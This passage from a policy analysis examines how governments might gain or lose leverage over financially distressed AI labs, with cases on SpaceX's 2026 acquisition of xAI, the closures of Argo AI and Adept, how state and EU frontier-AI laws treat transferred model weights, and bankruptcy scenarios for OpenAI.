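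Gulf money doesn't always reduce the US government's leverage. Suppose a distressed lab had an offer from MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investor, and the US government wanted the lab to accept outside testing. CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments, might have no authority over a passive stake, and would struggle to demand the tests even if it did. But officials could tell Abu Dhabi that they would look more favourably on its next application for US chips if MGX made testing a condition of its investment. An American investor that needed nothing from the government would be harder to influence.

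The government isn't known to have tried this. It would have to want the tests enough to risk a dispute over chips, and might have to give up some of what it wanted on China or investment to get them. Abu Dhabi could also decline to invest, leaving the lab to look for money again. Officials would also need to learn of the talks in time, and a passive investment requires no CFIUS filing that would alert them.

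## SpaceX and xAI, 2026: absorption by a government contractor

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, bought it on 2 February 2026. SpaceX launches satellites for the US armed forces and intelligence agencies, so the lab now belongs to a company the government already relied on.

SpaceX paid for xAI mainly in shares. Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) puts the valuations at $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, with xAI investors getting 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. Some xAI executives could take $75.46 a share in cash instead, according to GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. The Gulf funds that had backed xAI became SpaceX shareholders.

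Because Musk controlled both companies, the price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. But it was not drastically different from the $200 billion at which outside investors had valued xAI the previous September.

### Was xAI in trouble?

Nobody has shown that xAI was insolvent, and Fortune reported that it had raised $20 billion a month before the deal, including $2 billion from Tesla, Musk's car company. But it was spending quickly. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, reports that its AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, four times the 2024 figure. The business lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or more than $800 million a month. These figures include the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025.

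xAI also had expensive debts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue compared with SpaceX, much of it from Musk's other businesses. In March 2026 SpaceX borrowed $20 billion and used it to repay five sets of loans and notes that X and xAI had taken out, including notes that paid 12.5% interest. The new loan costs 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points more than a benchmark rate, probably less than half what the notes cost. SpaceX also agreed to put the proceeds of its listing towards repaying the loan. So xAI's old lenders got their money back, and the stock market was to supply much of what a distressed lab might otherwise have asked a government for.

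SpaceX could support xAI for a while, but not indefinitely. At the end of March it had $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities, and $29.1 billion of debt. The division made up mostly of Starlink, its satellite internet business, had an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, enough to cover about 70% of the AI loss.

The data centres were valuable in themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 of its Nvidia chips, although either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months. If xAI could have made a similar deal by itself, it had a second good alternative to public money.

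An offer from a company with the same owner improves the lab's outside option. The owner may also pay more than the market would, to protect his reputation or his earlier investment. Kornai's soft budget constraint could then apply to a private owner as well as to a state. Such a lab might still find a buyer in a crash, when ordinary buyers had withdrawn, as long as the owner's other companies could still raise money. After the purchase, the government has to look for leverage in something else the owner needs.

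### Why merger review probably didn't apply

US companies generally don't have to notify the authorities of a deal if the same person controls both sides. Control usually means holding at least half the votes or having the right to appoint half the board. Consilium Law, a legal blog, puts Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at 79%, but says that his exact rights at xAI were undisclosed and that neither company had confirmed whether it had filed.

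The companies appear to have relied on this exemption. In its accounts, SpaceX treats the two companies as having been under common control. The deal also took effect on the day Musk announced it, so they could have observed the usual 30-day wait only if they had filed well in advance. SpaceX's lawyers included antitrust specialists in Washington, Brussels and London, so the companies evidently took advice on the question (Gibson Dunn 2026).

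Tesla did have to notify the FTC of a much smaller transaction, the conversion of its $2 billion stake in xAI into SpaceX shares. Munene's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance* reports that the FTC ended the waiting period early and that its notice named Musk as the seller. Capital Brief's *Tesla gets the green light for converting xAI investment into SpaceX* puts the resulting stake at less than 1% of SpaceX. If the exemption applied, the $250 billion takeover that created the combined company did not need this approval.

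The authorities could still investigate the takeover under the Clayton Act. A commentary on JD Supra says an investigation is essential, because SpaceX is the only company that combines its own rockets, a satellite network and AI models with a plan to put data centres in orbit. It is reasonable to worry that rivals might need SpaceX's rockets to compete, but the market for orbital data centres hardly exists yet, and Musk already controlled both companies before they merged. A court might struggle to identify what competition the merger had removed.

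CFIUS had no obvious role either, since the buyer was American. Three days after the deal, Senators Warren and Kim (2026) asked the Defense Department about reports of hidden Chinese investment in SpaceX, but their letter was not about the purchase of xAI.

### How much SpaceX and the government need each other

About a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue came from US federal agencies. On the total of $18.7 billion in Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, that is roughly $3.7 billion. The main public figures for the relationship are:

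| Contract or purchase | Size |
|---|---|
| All federal agencies' purchases from SpaceX, 2025 | About $3.7bn |
| Space Force launches, awarded April 2025 | $5.9bn for 28 of 54 planned missions, ordered up to 2029 |
| Spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, 2021 | $1.8bn, according to press reports |
| Defense Department AI contract with xAI, July 2025 | Up to $200m |

SpaceX warns investors that the government can end its contracts with the company for convenience. SpaceX also needs launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration and radio spectrum from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In May 2026, three months after the merger, the FCC approved SpaceX's $19.6 billion purchase of spectrum licences for its mobile service. The federal government therefore controlled something SpaceX badly wanted soon after SpaceX acquired a frontier lab. The government isn't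 known to have asked for anything concerning xAI, and a spectrum regulator would have struggled to justify asking for tests of a chatbot.

The government would find SpaceX hard to replace. The other two winners of the Space Force contracts got 26 missions between them, and couldn't quickly take on SpaceX's 28 as well. NASA relies on SpaceX's Dragon capsule to take its astronauts to the International Space Station. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk said he would start retiring Dragon. He withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to the Defense Department and NASA to cancel.

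SpaceX may also be growing less dependent on federal money. Anthropic's payments would come to $15 billion a year, about four times what federal agencies spent with SpaceX in 2025. Of SpaceX's 165 Falcon launches that year, 122 were for its own purposes, mostly Starlink. The company has told investors it may put its own payloads ahead of further government work.

Suppose cancelling a group of launches would cost SpaceX 3 units in lost profit and cost the government 8 in delays and replacements. By threatening to cancel, the government could obtain safety conditions that cost SpaceX at most 3, and even then SpaceX would have good reason to doubt the threat. A threat to stop buying Grok would be more credible, because the government can get AI models from several other companies. But the Grok contract is worth at most $200 million, so the threat wouldn't put much pressure on a company of SpaceX's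 size.

The purchase may have given Washington some new powers over the lab. Contractors that do classified work need security clearances and must limit the influence of foreign owners. The Defense Department also requires contractors to meet cybersecurity standards before they win new work. Officials could use these rules to ask who has access to Grok's weights, at least where the lab shares staff or systems with defence programmes. But the rules protect government information, so they may not cover a model that SpaceX develops for the public.

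Brazil has shown that a government can pressure one of Musk's companies through another. In August 2024 its Supreme Court froze Starlink's Brazilian assets because of alleged violations by X, which SpaceX didn't own at the time. X later paid its fines and appointed a legal representative in the country, but Brazil had also blocked X nationwide, so it's unclear how much the freeze contributed. Brazil also had less to lose than the United States would, because it didn't depend on SpaceX to launch its military satellites.

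### What the states could still do

California acted against xAI shortly before the merger. In the last weeks of 2025, people had begun using Grok to "undress" women and children in ordinary photographs. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, and on 16 January 2026 he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). He told the company to stop creating or facilitating sexual images of children and of adults who hadn't consented, and to report within five days on what it was doing. The letter cited state laws that already prohibited this material, but it wasn't a court order.

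X had announced limits on editing pictures of real people two days earlier, after complaints from several countries, so California deserves only part of the credit. SpaceX still listed Grok's "spicy" image mode as a feature in June and warned investors that it might produce nonconsensual images. California isn't known to have sued or reached a settlement.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok, according to Stanciuc's *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026). AP's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that the states are suing several of Musk's companies. They want civil penalties and accuse SpaceX of falsely marketing Grok and X as generally safe, according to The News' *Two States sue SpaceX over Grok-generated deepfakes and alleged safety failures*.

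These states are in a better position than Kentucky was with Character.AI. SpaceX bought the whole lab, so the product, the engineers and the money are in one group of companies. If the states win, SpaceX can pay the penalties and change Grok, but it can also afford to fight them for years.

xAI's own lawsuit against California has continued under the new owner. Since 1 January 2026 a state law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained their systems on. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech and would expose trade secrets. In early March a federal judge refused to suspend the law. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports, but the company had to show that it was likely to. In Bloomberg Law's *X.AI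 Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticises its reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

xAI appealed, and the case was before the federal appeals court in July, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief supporting disclosure. No decision on the appeal was known by late November, so California could still enforce the law. The state didn't have to offer xAI anything to get this duty, and a change of owner couldn't remove it. But a summary of training data reveals little about whether a model is dangerous.

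### xAI's safety commitments

xAI had published a risk management framework in August 2025, and SpaceX isn't known to have announced any change to it because of the merger. California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes it harder to drop such commitments quietly. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. X's revenue had already taken xAI past the law's size threshold, so the merger didn't change these duties.

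There is some evidence about safety at the lab since the deal, but it doesn't settle whether the commitments changed in practice. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports on a September release, but improvements to one model don't oblige the company to keep them in the next. In June a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns (*xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, Claims Journal, 2026).

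The merger did make some information public, because SpaceX could not sell shares without disclosing the AI business's losses and describing the investigations it faced. A private lab could have kept most of this to itself.

### If an unrelated company had bought xAI

SpaceX has followed more of the usual process when buying companies that Musk didn't control. It notified the FTC that it was buying Mesh, a maker of networking hardware, and the agency cleared the deal early, PYMNTS reports. In April 2026 it got an option to buy Cursor, an AI coding company, for $60 billion. In August it was still completing that purchase, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. Merger review is a likely reason for the wait, though the companies haven't confirmed it.

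If Google or Microsoft had offered $250 billion for xAI, the buyer would have had to notify the US authorities and probably the European Commission. Both companies compete directly with Grok, so a long investigation would have been likely. At its rate of loss in early 2026, xAI's AI business would have lost about $5 billion in six months, and the lab would have had to finance that without knowing whether the sale would go ahead. The wait would have given a government offering a rescue more leverage, but the competition authorities could only have asked for remedies such as keeping Grok available on rival cloud services.

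Few labs could do what xAI did. OpenAI and Anthropic have no sister company under the same controlling owner, so any buyer would almost certainly have to go through merger review.

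## Adept and Argo AI: closing without a rescue or an auction

SpaceX took over all of xAI, but other developers have ended more quietly, after their owners stopped funding them or their leaders left. Argo AI, which developed self-driving technology, closed in October 2022. Adept, which built AI agents to operate office software, lost most of its staff to Amazon in June 2024. Neither went through bankruptcy court or is known to have asked a government for help.

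### Argo AI's owners stop paying

Ford committed $1 billion to Argo in 2017. Volkswagen agreed to invest another $2.6 billion, made up of $1 billion in cash and its European self-driving unit, which had more than 200 employees. By July 2020 the two carmakers each owned 39% of Argo, which was valued at $7.5 billion, Quartz reports.

Two years later Argo had more than 2,000 workers and couldn't find other investors, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale" for self-driving cars. Raymunt (2022) reported that Ford moved its money to driver-assistance technology, which it considered more achievable.

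*Ford, VW End Self-Driving Operations, Argo Closed* (Hope, 2022) quotes Argo's statement that it decided to close "in coordination with our shareholders". Employees learned of the closure at a company meeting on 26 October. Some would get job offers from Ford or Volkswagen and the rest would get severance pay, SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022) reports. Ford later put about 550 former Argo employees into a new driver-assistance subsidiary, Latitude AI. The carmakers also absorbed Argo's technology, though public accounts are vague about how they divided it.

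No official is known to have intervened. American states regulate the testing of self-driving cars on public roads, but a company doesn't need permission to stop testing.

### Adept loses its leaders

Adept had raised more than $410 million at a valuation above $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). GeekWire reports that Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders left for Amazon, which also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's technology.

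GeekWire's first report mentioned only "a few other employees" leaving with them, but *Amazon Onboards Adept* says Amazon hired two-thirds of the staff. AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024) reports that about 20 stayed. If both figures are right, Adept had about 60 employees and lost about 40.

Adept had struggled with the rising cost of training models and decided to focus on products it could already sell to businesses. Semafor reported that its investors would get their money back. According to Mobile World Live, Amazon said that Adept had chosen this direction before the two companies began dealing with each other. That account helps Amazon because it suggests that Amazon didn't remove a competitor, but it is consistent with Adept's own explanation.

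Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024) reported that the FTC had informally asked Amazon for details of the deal. The agency isn't known to have taken the matter further. Adept isn't known to have announced a formal closure, so officials have had no obvious date to ask what would happen to its models.

### Why a quiet ending leaves so little to bargain with

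In the bargaining model, the government should find it easiest to impose conditions on a lab whose only alternative is a wind-down, because A, the value of the alternative, is low. But R, the value of a rescue, can be low too. Ford no longer wanted to build robotaxis, so public money to keep building them would have been worth little to it. Suppose a rescue was worth 3 to the owners of a failing lab, and the staff and technology they could take after closing it were worth 2. The government could impose conditions only if somebody started talks, and those conditions could reduce the rescue's value to the owners by at most 1.

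Merger review, CFIUS review and a bankruptcy judge's approval all depend on a transaction, and a lab's owners can close it without starting any of them. Ford and Volkswagen could stop funding Argo and offer its engineers jobs without a transaction that obviously needed approval. Adept did make a deal, but it had the same form as Microsoft's with Inflection and probably needed no filing either.

The one notice officials might receive is under the federal WARN Act, which generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to notify the workers and state and local officials 60 days before a closure or mass layoff. Officials can't use the notice to stop the closure, and the employer doesn't have to mention any models in it. Adept was probably too small for the law to apply.

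### What is left to control

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single drive. A closing lab can therefore keep its weights for almost nothing. It can also delete, sell or publish them. Deletion is hard to verify because a cloud provider, a customer or a former employee may have a copy. Publication is irreversible, so nobody could have recalled the weights of the two small models Adept had published in 2023 when its leaders left.

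A failing lab may lose the staff who protect the public from its model before it gives up the model itself. While the lab runs the model on its own servers, these staff can watch for misuse and block accounts, but they bring in no revenue, so they are easy to cut. Once somebody else has the weights, the lab can't monitor how the model is used.

A government without bargaining power can still rely on existing law, if the law applies to whoever ends up with the weights.

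### Do legal duties follow the weights?

SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, applies to developers who train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

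Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. There is no revenue threshold. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The table applies these definitions to three situations that could follow a lab's failure.

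| Situation | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's revenue falls below $500m | It loses its "large" status the next year but keeps some duties | No change |
| A buyer of the weights only runs the model | The purchase doesn't make it a frontier developer | Not a provider if it only uses the model internally; unclear if it sells access under its own name |
| A buyer trains the model further | Unclear if it adds less than 10²⁶ operations itself | Generally a provider if it adds more than a third of the original compute |

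A lab that earned $600 million in 2026 and $200 million in 2027 would remain a large developer until the end of 2027. From 2028 it would no longer have to publish a safety framework or send officials summaries of its risk assessments. It would still have to publish a basic report when it deployed a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. But the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so neither act lets officials fine a small lab that hides an incident. An attorney general might try a general consumer protection law instead.

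Affiliates' revenue could keep a failing lab above the threshold. Both laws count the revenue of companies that control the lab, but neither defines control. If Argo had been a frontier developer, Ford and Volkswagen could each have argued that a 39% stake didn't give it control, and Argo might have counted as small despite being backed by two of the world's largest carmakers.

A buyer that only runs the model falls outside both laws because they depend on who trained it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law excludes companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models. The seller would remain a frontier developer because it "has trained" the model, but it would no longer control the weights. If the seller then dissolved, there might be no one left with a duty to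 report an accident.

The result changes if the buyer takes over the company instead. The legal entity that trained the model would still exist and keep its duties, and the buyer's revenue could make that entity count as large. A buyer that wanted to avoid these laws would prefer to buy only the weights. A buyer that already trained frontier models would gain less from this, because its safety framework must cover "its" frontier models, which would probably include purchased ones.

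European law is less clear about purchased models. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act treats anyone who puts their own name on an existing system as its provider. It has no equally explicit rule for general-purpose models. A buyer that offered a failed lab's model under a new name might count as the provider, but could argue that it had neither developed the model nor commissioned it.

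Further training is the hardest case. Suppose the original lab used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and the buyer adds 10²⁴, or 0.5%. The result is still a frontier model in California and New York, because both laws count the original training run together with later modifications. But they define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the buyer has used only a hundredth of that amount, so it could argue that it is not one. The counterargument is that the definition refers back to the rule for counting compute, which includes the original run. The buyer's reading seems more natural, though no court is known to have decided the point. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute, which here would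 be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Even a large developer can sell its weights without breaking either state's law. Its framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized" transfer, but a board-approved sale is authorised. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so if someone stole a closed lab's weights and hadn't yet hurt anyone, the lab might have nothing to report to officials.

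### The clause New York dropped

Under an early print of New York's RAISE bill, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the "large developer" and took on its duties. Baker McKenzie noted that the clause was still in the bill when the legislature sent it to the governor. The amendments signed in March 2026 replaced the whole article and dropped the clause.

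That early print would also have suited distressed labs better. It defined large developers by what they had spent on computing power, so a lab couldn't lose that status by losing customers. The amendment replaced this definition with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The early print also treated the theft of weights as a reportable incident when it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

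But the old clause had a large gap. The duties wouldn't have transferred if the seller kept any of the rights, so the clause wouldn't have applied to a non-exclusive licence like the one Amazon took from Adept.

A weaker provision on transfers remains. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement names the developer's main owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Although the penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a large frontier model, only large frontier developers have a duty to file, so the state might learn of a sale without gaining any power over the buyer.

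Either state could close the gap. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. New York's office can make rules, though they probably couldn't extend the law to people its definitions leave out. But Congress might limit what states can do. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a House bill that originally would have barred states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. In November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws survive, but the new text wasn't yet public.

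### Midlantic and abandoned property

If a closing lab does go bankrupt, a trustee may take over its property. Trustees can normally abandon anything that is worthless or costs too much to keep, but the Supreme Court limited that power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste-oil company, had stored oil contaminated with toxic chemicals in leaking containers. Its trustee dismissed the guards, shut down the fire-suppression system and abandoned the New York site, leaving the state and city to pay about $2.5 million to make it safe.

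The court held, five to four, that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. If a trustee stopped paying for the security of a server holding dangerous AI model weights, that would be similar to dismissing Quanta's guards.

No court is known to have applied *Midlantic* to model weights, and there are several reasons to doubt it would help much. The state would need a safety law that the trustee was about to break, but the California and New York laws mostly require disclosure. Many lower courts have applied *Midlantic* only where the danger was imminent. Leaking oil meets that test more easily than an encrypted drive, whose contents may never harm anyone. Weights are also cheap to store and may be valuable, so a trustee would usually want to sell them rather than abandon them, and *Midlantic*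 doesn't govern sales.

### Could closure reduce the risk?

Some people would argue that the government should welcome a lab's closure and ask only that someone secure or delete the weights. In their view, if competition pushes labs to release models before testing them properly, having one fewer lab reduces the pressure on the rest. A closed lab also trains no new models, while a government that rescued it would be paying to keep another competitor in business.

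Argo gives this view some support. Ford moved engineers from fully self-driving cars to less ambitious driver assistance, so at least some of the original work stopped. Adept is evidence against it, and is closer to what would probably happen at a frontier lab. Its founders joined an Amazon team working on artificial general intelligence, with far more money and computing power than before. The number of competitors fell, but Amazon, one of the strongest, gained most of Adept's team.

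The effect also depends on which lab closes. A lab that can't raise money is often behind the leaders, so its closure may have little effect on them. If it was unusually careful, its closure could leave the field less cautious on average. Rivals can also rent the chips it no longer uses.

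## OpenAI: which alternatives exist for a lab of its size

Amazon could take on most of Adept's team with little effect on its own accounts. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is so much larger that some of the usual alternatives to a public rescue may not be available to it. OpenAI hasn't failed, and investors were still funding it in late 2026, but it relies on them to cover very large losses. This section covers what would happen if they stopped.

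### What OpenAI earns and spends

OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 50% more than in the second, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays CNBC's reporting. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares. With that pay included, the loss was $13.5 billion, which matches the *Financial Times* figure in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. OpenAI's costs for the quarter were therefore about $23.5 billion, and its revenue covered 43% of them.

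The cash forecasts come from unnamed sources. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure presumably depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion, as OpenAI expects. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February that its planned spending on computing totaled about $600 billion, and in July that it totaled $856 billion. The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion in cash, less than it had forecast earlier.

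Investors became more cautious in the autumn. OpenAI had wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed sources cited in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). CNBC later put the total at $15 billion, which would last four months at the 2026 rate of spending. OpenAI also has whatever remains of the $122 billion it raised in March. But it has postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, and TechCentral.ie notes that the company has no official credit rating, which makes affordable loans hard to get.

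### Spending less

OpenAI's simplest alternative to a rescue would be to cut its computing bill. It could drop its non-binding spending commitments without going to court. Suppliers with binding contracts might agree to lower prices or later payments, because they could lose more in a bankruptcy. If a supplier expected 100 from a contract but only 20 from a bankrupt OpenAI, it would be better off accepting 50.

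Some of OpenAI's suppliers are also shareholders. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, Nairametrics reports. If OpenAI collapsed, Amazon and Nvidia would lose a large customer as well as much of their investment, so they would probably consider lending it more money before it had to ask a government for help.

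If OpenAI cancelled its largest training runs, a government would get something like a limit on training without having to bargain for it. But a company short of money might also release models sooner or cut its safety staff.

### Buying the company or hiring its staff

The eight largest American technology companies were together worth $22 trillion in March 2026, an average of $2.75 trillion each, according to the Open Markets Institute. If a company of average size bought OpenAI for $1.25 trillion in its own shares, OpenAI's owners would hold about 31% of the combined company. The price would be much lower if OpenAI were failing, but the buyer would also take on its losses and contracts. Some buyers could afford the losses. Ramzanali puts the 2026 investment plans of the five big cloud and data-centre companies at about $700 billion, and OpenAI's expected cash burn is about 6% of that.

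Merger review would be a much bigger obstacle to a sale of OpenAI than it was to Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Google competes directly with ChatGPT, Microsoft sells its own AI assistant, and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic. Nvidia supplies chips to nearly all of OpenAI's rivals. Apple would probably raise fewer concerns because it doesn't sell a leading chatbot, but it isn't known to want to buy OpenAI.

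The companies could argue that OpenAI was going to fail anyway. The US Supreme Court accepts this defence only if the target faces a grave probability of failure, has little or no prospect of reorganising, and has no other available buyer. A lab with $35 billion in annual revenue would struggle to show that it couldn't reorganise and survive in a smaller form. Competition authorities could therefore put serious pressure on a buyer, but only over matters such as rivals' access to chips and cloud services.

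A buyer would also need the cooperation of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling interest, and the board refused.

Hiring OpenAI's staff would be easier. When the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated Altman within days. OpenAI now has several thousand employees. No single company would want all of them, but several companies could hire the most sought-after researchers.

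These departures would be more likely because OpenAI pays its staff heavily in shares. In the third quarter of 2026, it did so at a rate of more than $10 billion a year. If employees lost confidence in the value of the shares, OpenAI would have to pay them more in cash or lose them. Replacing all the share pay with cash would raise its annual cash burn from $45 billion to more than $55 billion, just when it was running out of money.

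### Could state funds cover the losses?

Gulf investors are already involved in OpenAI. Abu Dhabi's MGX took part in the November round, according to two unnamed investors cited in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Rescuing OpenAI would take far more money. Its expected cash burn for 2026 and 2027 is $85 billion, most of the $100 billion or more that Anthropic's chief executive thought was available in the Middle East. The projected $278 billion is more than half of Qatar's $524 billion sovereign fund.

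A group of funds could probably keep OpenAI going for a year, especially if OpenAI cut its spending. The funds would probably want board seats or control over the budget in return, which would let CFIUS review the deal.

SoftBank could also lead a rescue, though CFIUS would treat it as a foreign investor too. When SoftBank bought control of the American phone company Sprint in 2013, it accepted a government-approved security director on Sprint's board and gave officials a say over some of the network equipment. A similar agreement could give officials some control over access to OpenAI's weights.

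### What a bankruptcy court could sell

If OpenAI filed for Chapter 11, it could offer its brand, customer contracts, software, weights and any chips it owned in a Section 363 sale, as Character.AI did with its platform. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so states would presumably raise the same objections about private conversations.

Much of the computing power OpenAI uses belongs to other companies. In October 2025 it contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025), and it also has large agreements with Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. A bankruptcy court can help OpenAI keep, transfer or abandon its right to use those companies' chips, but it can't sell the chips themselves.

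Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code governs that choice. A bankrupt company can keep a contract if it pays what it owes and shows that it can meet future bills. It can usually transfer the contract to a buyer who can meet those bills, even if the contract forbids transfers. It can also reject the contract, which counts as a breach and leaves the supplier with a claim for damages.

Suppose OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 billion a year for computing power for another five years, and the market price had fallen to $6 billion. A buyer wouldn't want the contract, so OpenAI would reject it. The supplier could rent the chips to someone else and claim the difference of $4 billion a year, or $20 billion before discounting to present value. If unsecured creditors recovered 10%, the supplier would get $2 billion. The Bankruptcy Code limits a landlord's claim on a lease of land or buildings, generally to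 between one and three years' rent, but that limit probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary cloud contract.

Rejecting the contract could then put the supplier in financial trouble. In the opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz puts CoreWeave's debt at about $50 billion and says some of its bonds were yielding almost 18%. If a company like that lost its payments from OpenAI and defaulted, its lenders could seize the chips securing their loans. The lenders would then rent or sell the chips to the highest bidder, possibly a rival lab. The US government would have a clear say only if the chips were going abroad, because exporting the most advanced ones to many countries requires a licence.

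OpenAI would also need money to operate during the bankruptcy, $3.75 billion a month at its 2026 rate. Private lenders finance bankrupt companies, and one of the largest such loans, about $8 billion, went to the chemicals company LyondellBasell in 2009. At that rate, a loan of the same size would last OpenAI just over two months. OpenAI would spend less in bankruptcy, since it could stop training new models and reject expensive contracts, but serving ChatGPT's users would still cost a great deal.

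A court sale of OpenAI might need public money. Perhaps the closest precedent for the amount is General Motors, which needed about $33 billion for its 2009 bankruptcy and borrowed it from the US and Canadian governments because private lenders wouldn't provide it. If the government lent to OpenAI, it could influence the sale, since lenders to bankrupt companies often set deadlines and can refuse to finance a sale they dislike. It could require that the weights be sold only to a buyer with approved security. But Microsoft or Nvidia might lend the money first, and they would have their own preferences about who buys the company.

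### Selling the weights

Weights are awkward to auction because the seller can supply them to any number of buyers. Suppose one bidder offered $20 billion for exclusive ownership, while five others would each pay $6 billion for a licence. The creditors would prefer to sell the licences, which would raise $30 billion. Five more companies would then have copies, and OpenAI would still have the original. Someone would have to pay to protect or delete the original when OpenAI closed.

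The auction would also have to be quick. Schneier and Sanders say that frontier models lose much of their value within months because newer ones replace them. If a model lost 10% of its value each month, weights worth $20 billion at the filing would be worth $16.2 billion after two months. A judge who paused the sale to examine a buyer's security would cost the creditors money.

OpenAI might also have difficulty transferring its licences to train on publishers' content. If copyright law requires the owner's consent to transfer a licence, a bankrupt company generally still needs that consent, and in Delaware it may need consent even to keep the licence.

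A sale to a foreign buyer would raise questions about export controls. The Commerce Department isn't known to have replaced the abandoned Biden administration rule that required licences to export advanced model weights. Older controls still restrict transfers to sanctioned countries, to companies on the department's Entity List, and for certain military or weapons uses.

The department can also act quickly against a particular export by telling a company in writing that an item needs an export licence because of the risk of military use, as it did with some of Nvidia's AI chips in 2022 and 2025. A letter about OpenAI's weights could stop a transfer while officials negotiated terms, whether the weights were being sold or licensed. CFIUS could review a foreign purchase of the business but might have no authority if a foreign company only licensed the weights. Neither power would help if the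 buyer were American.

### What Microsoft would keep

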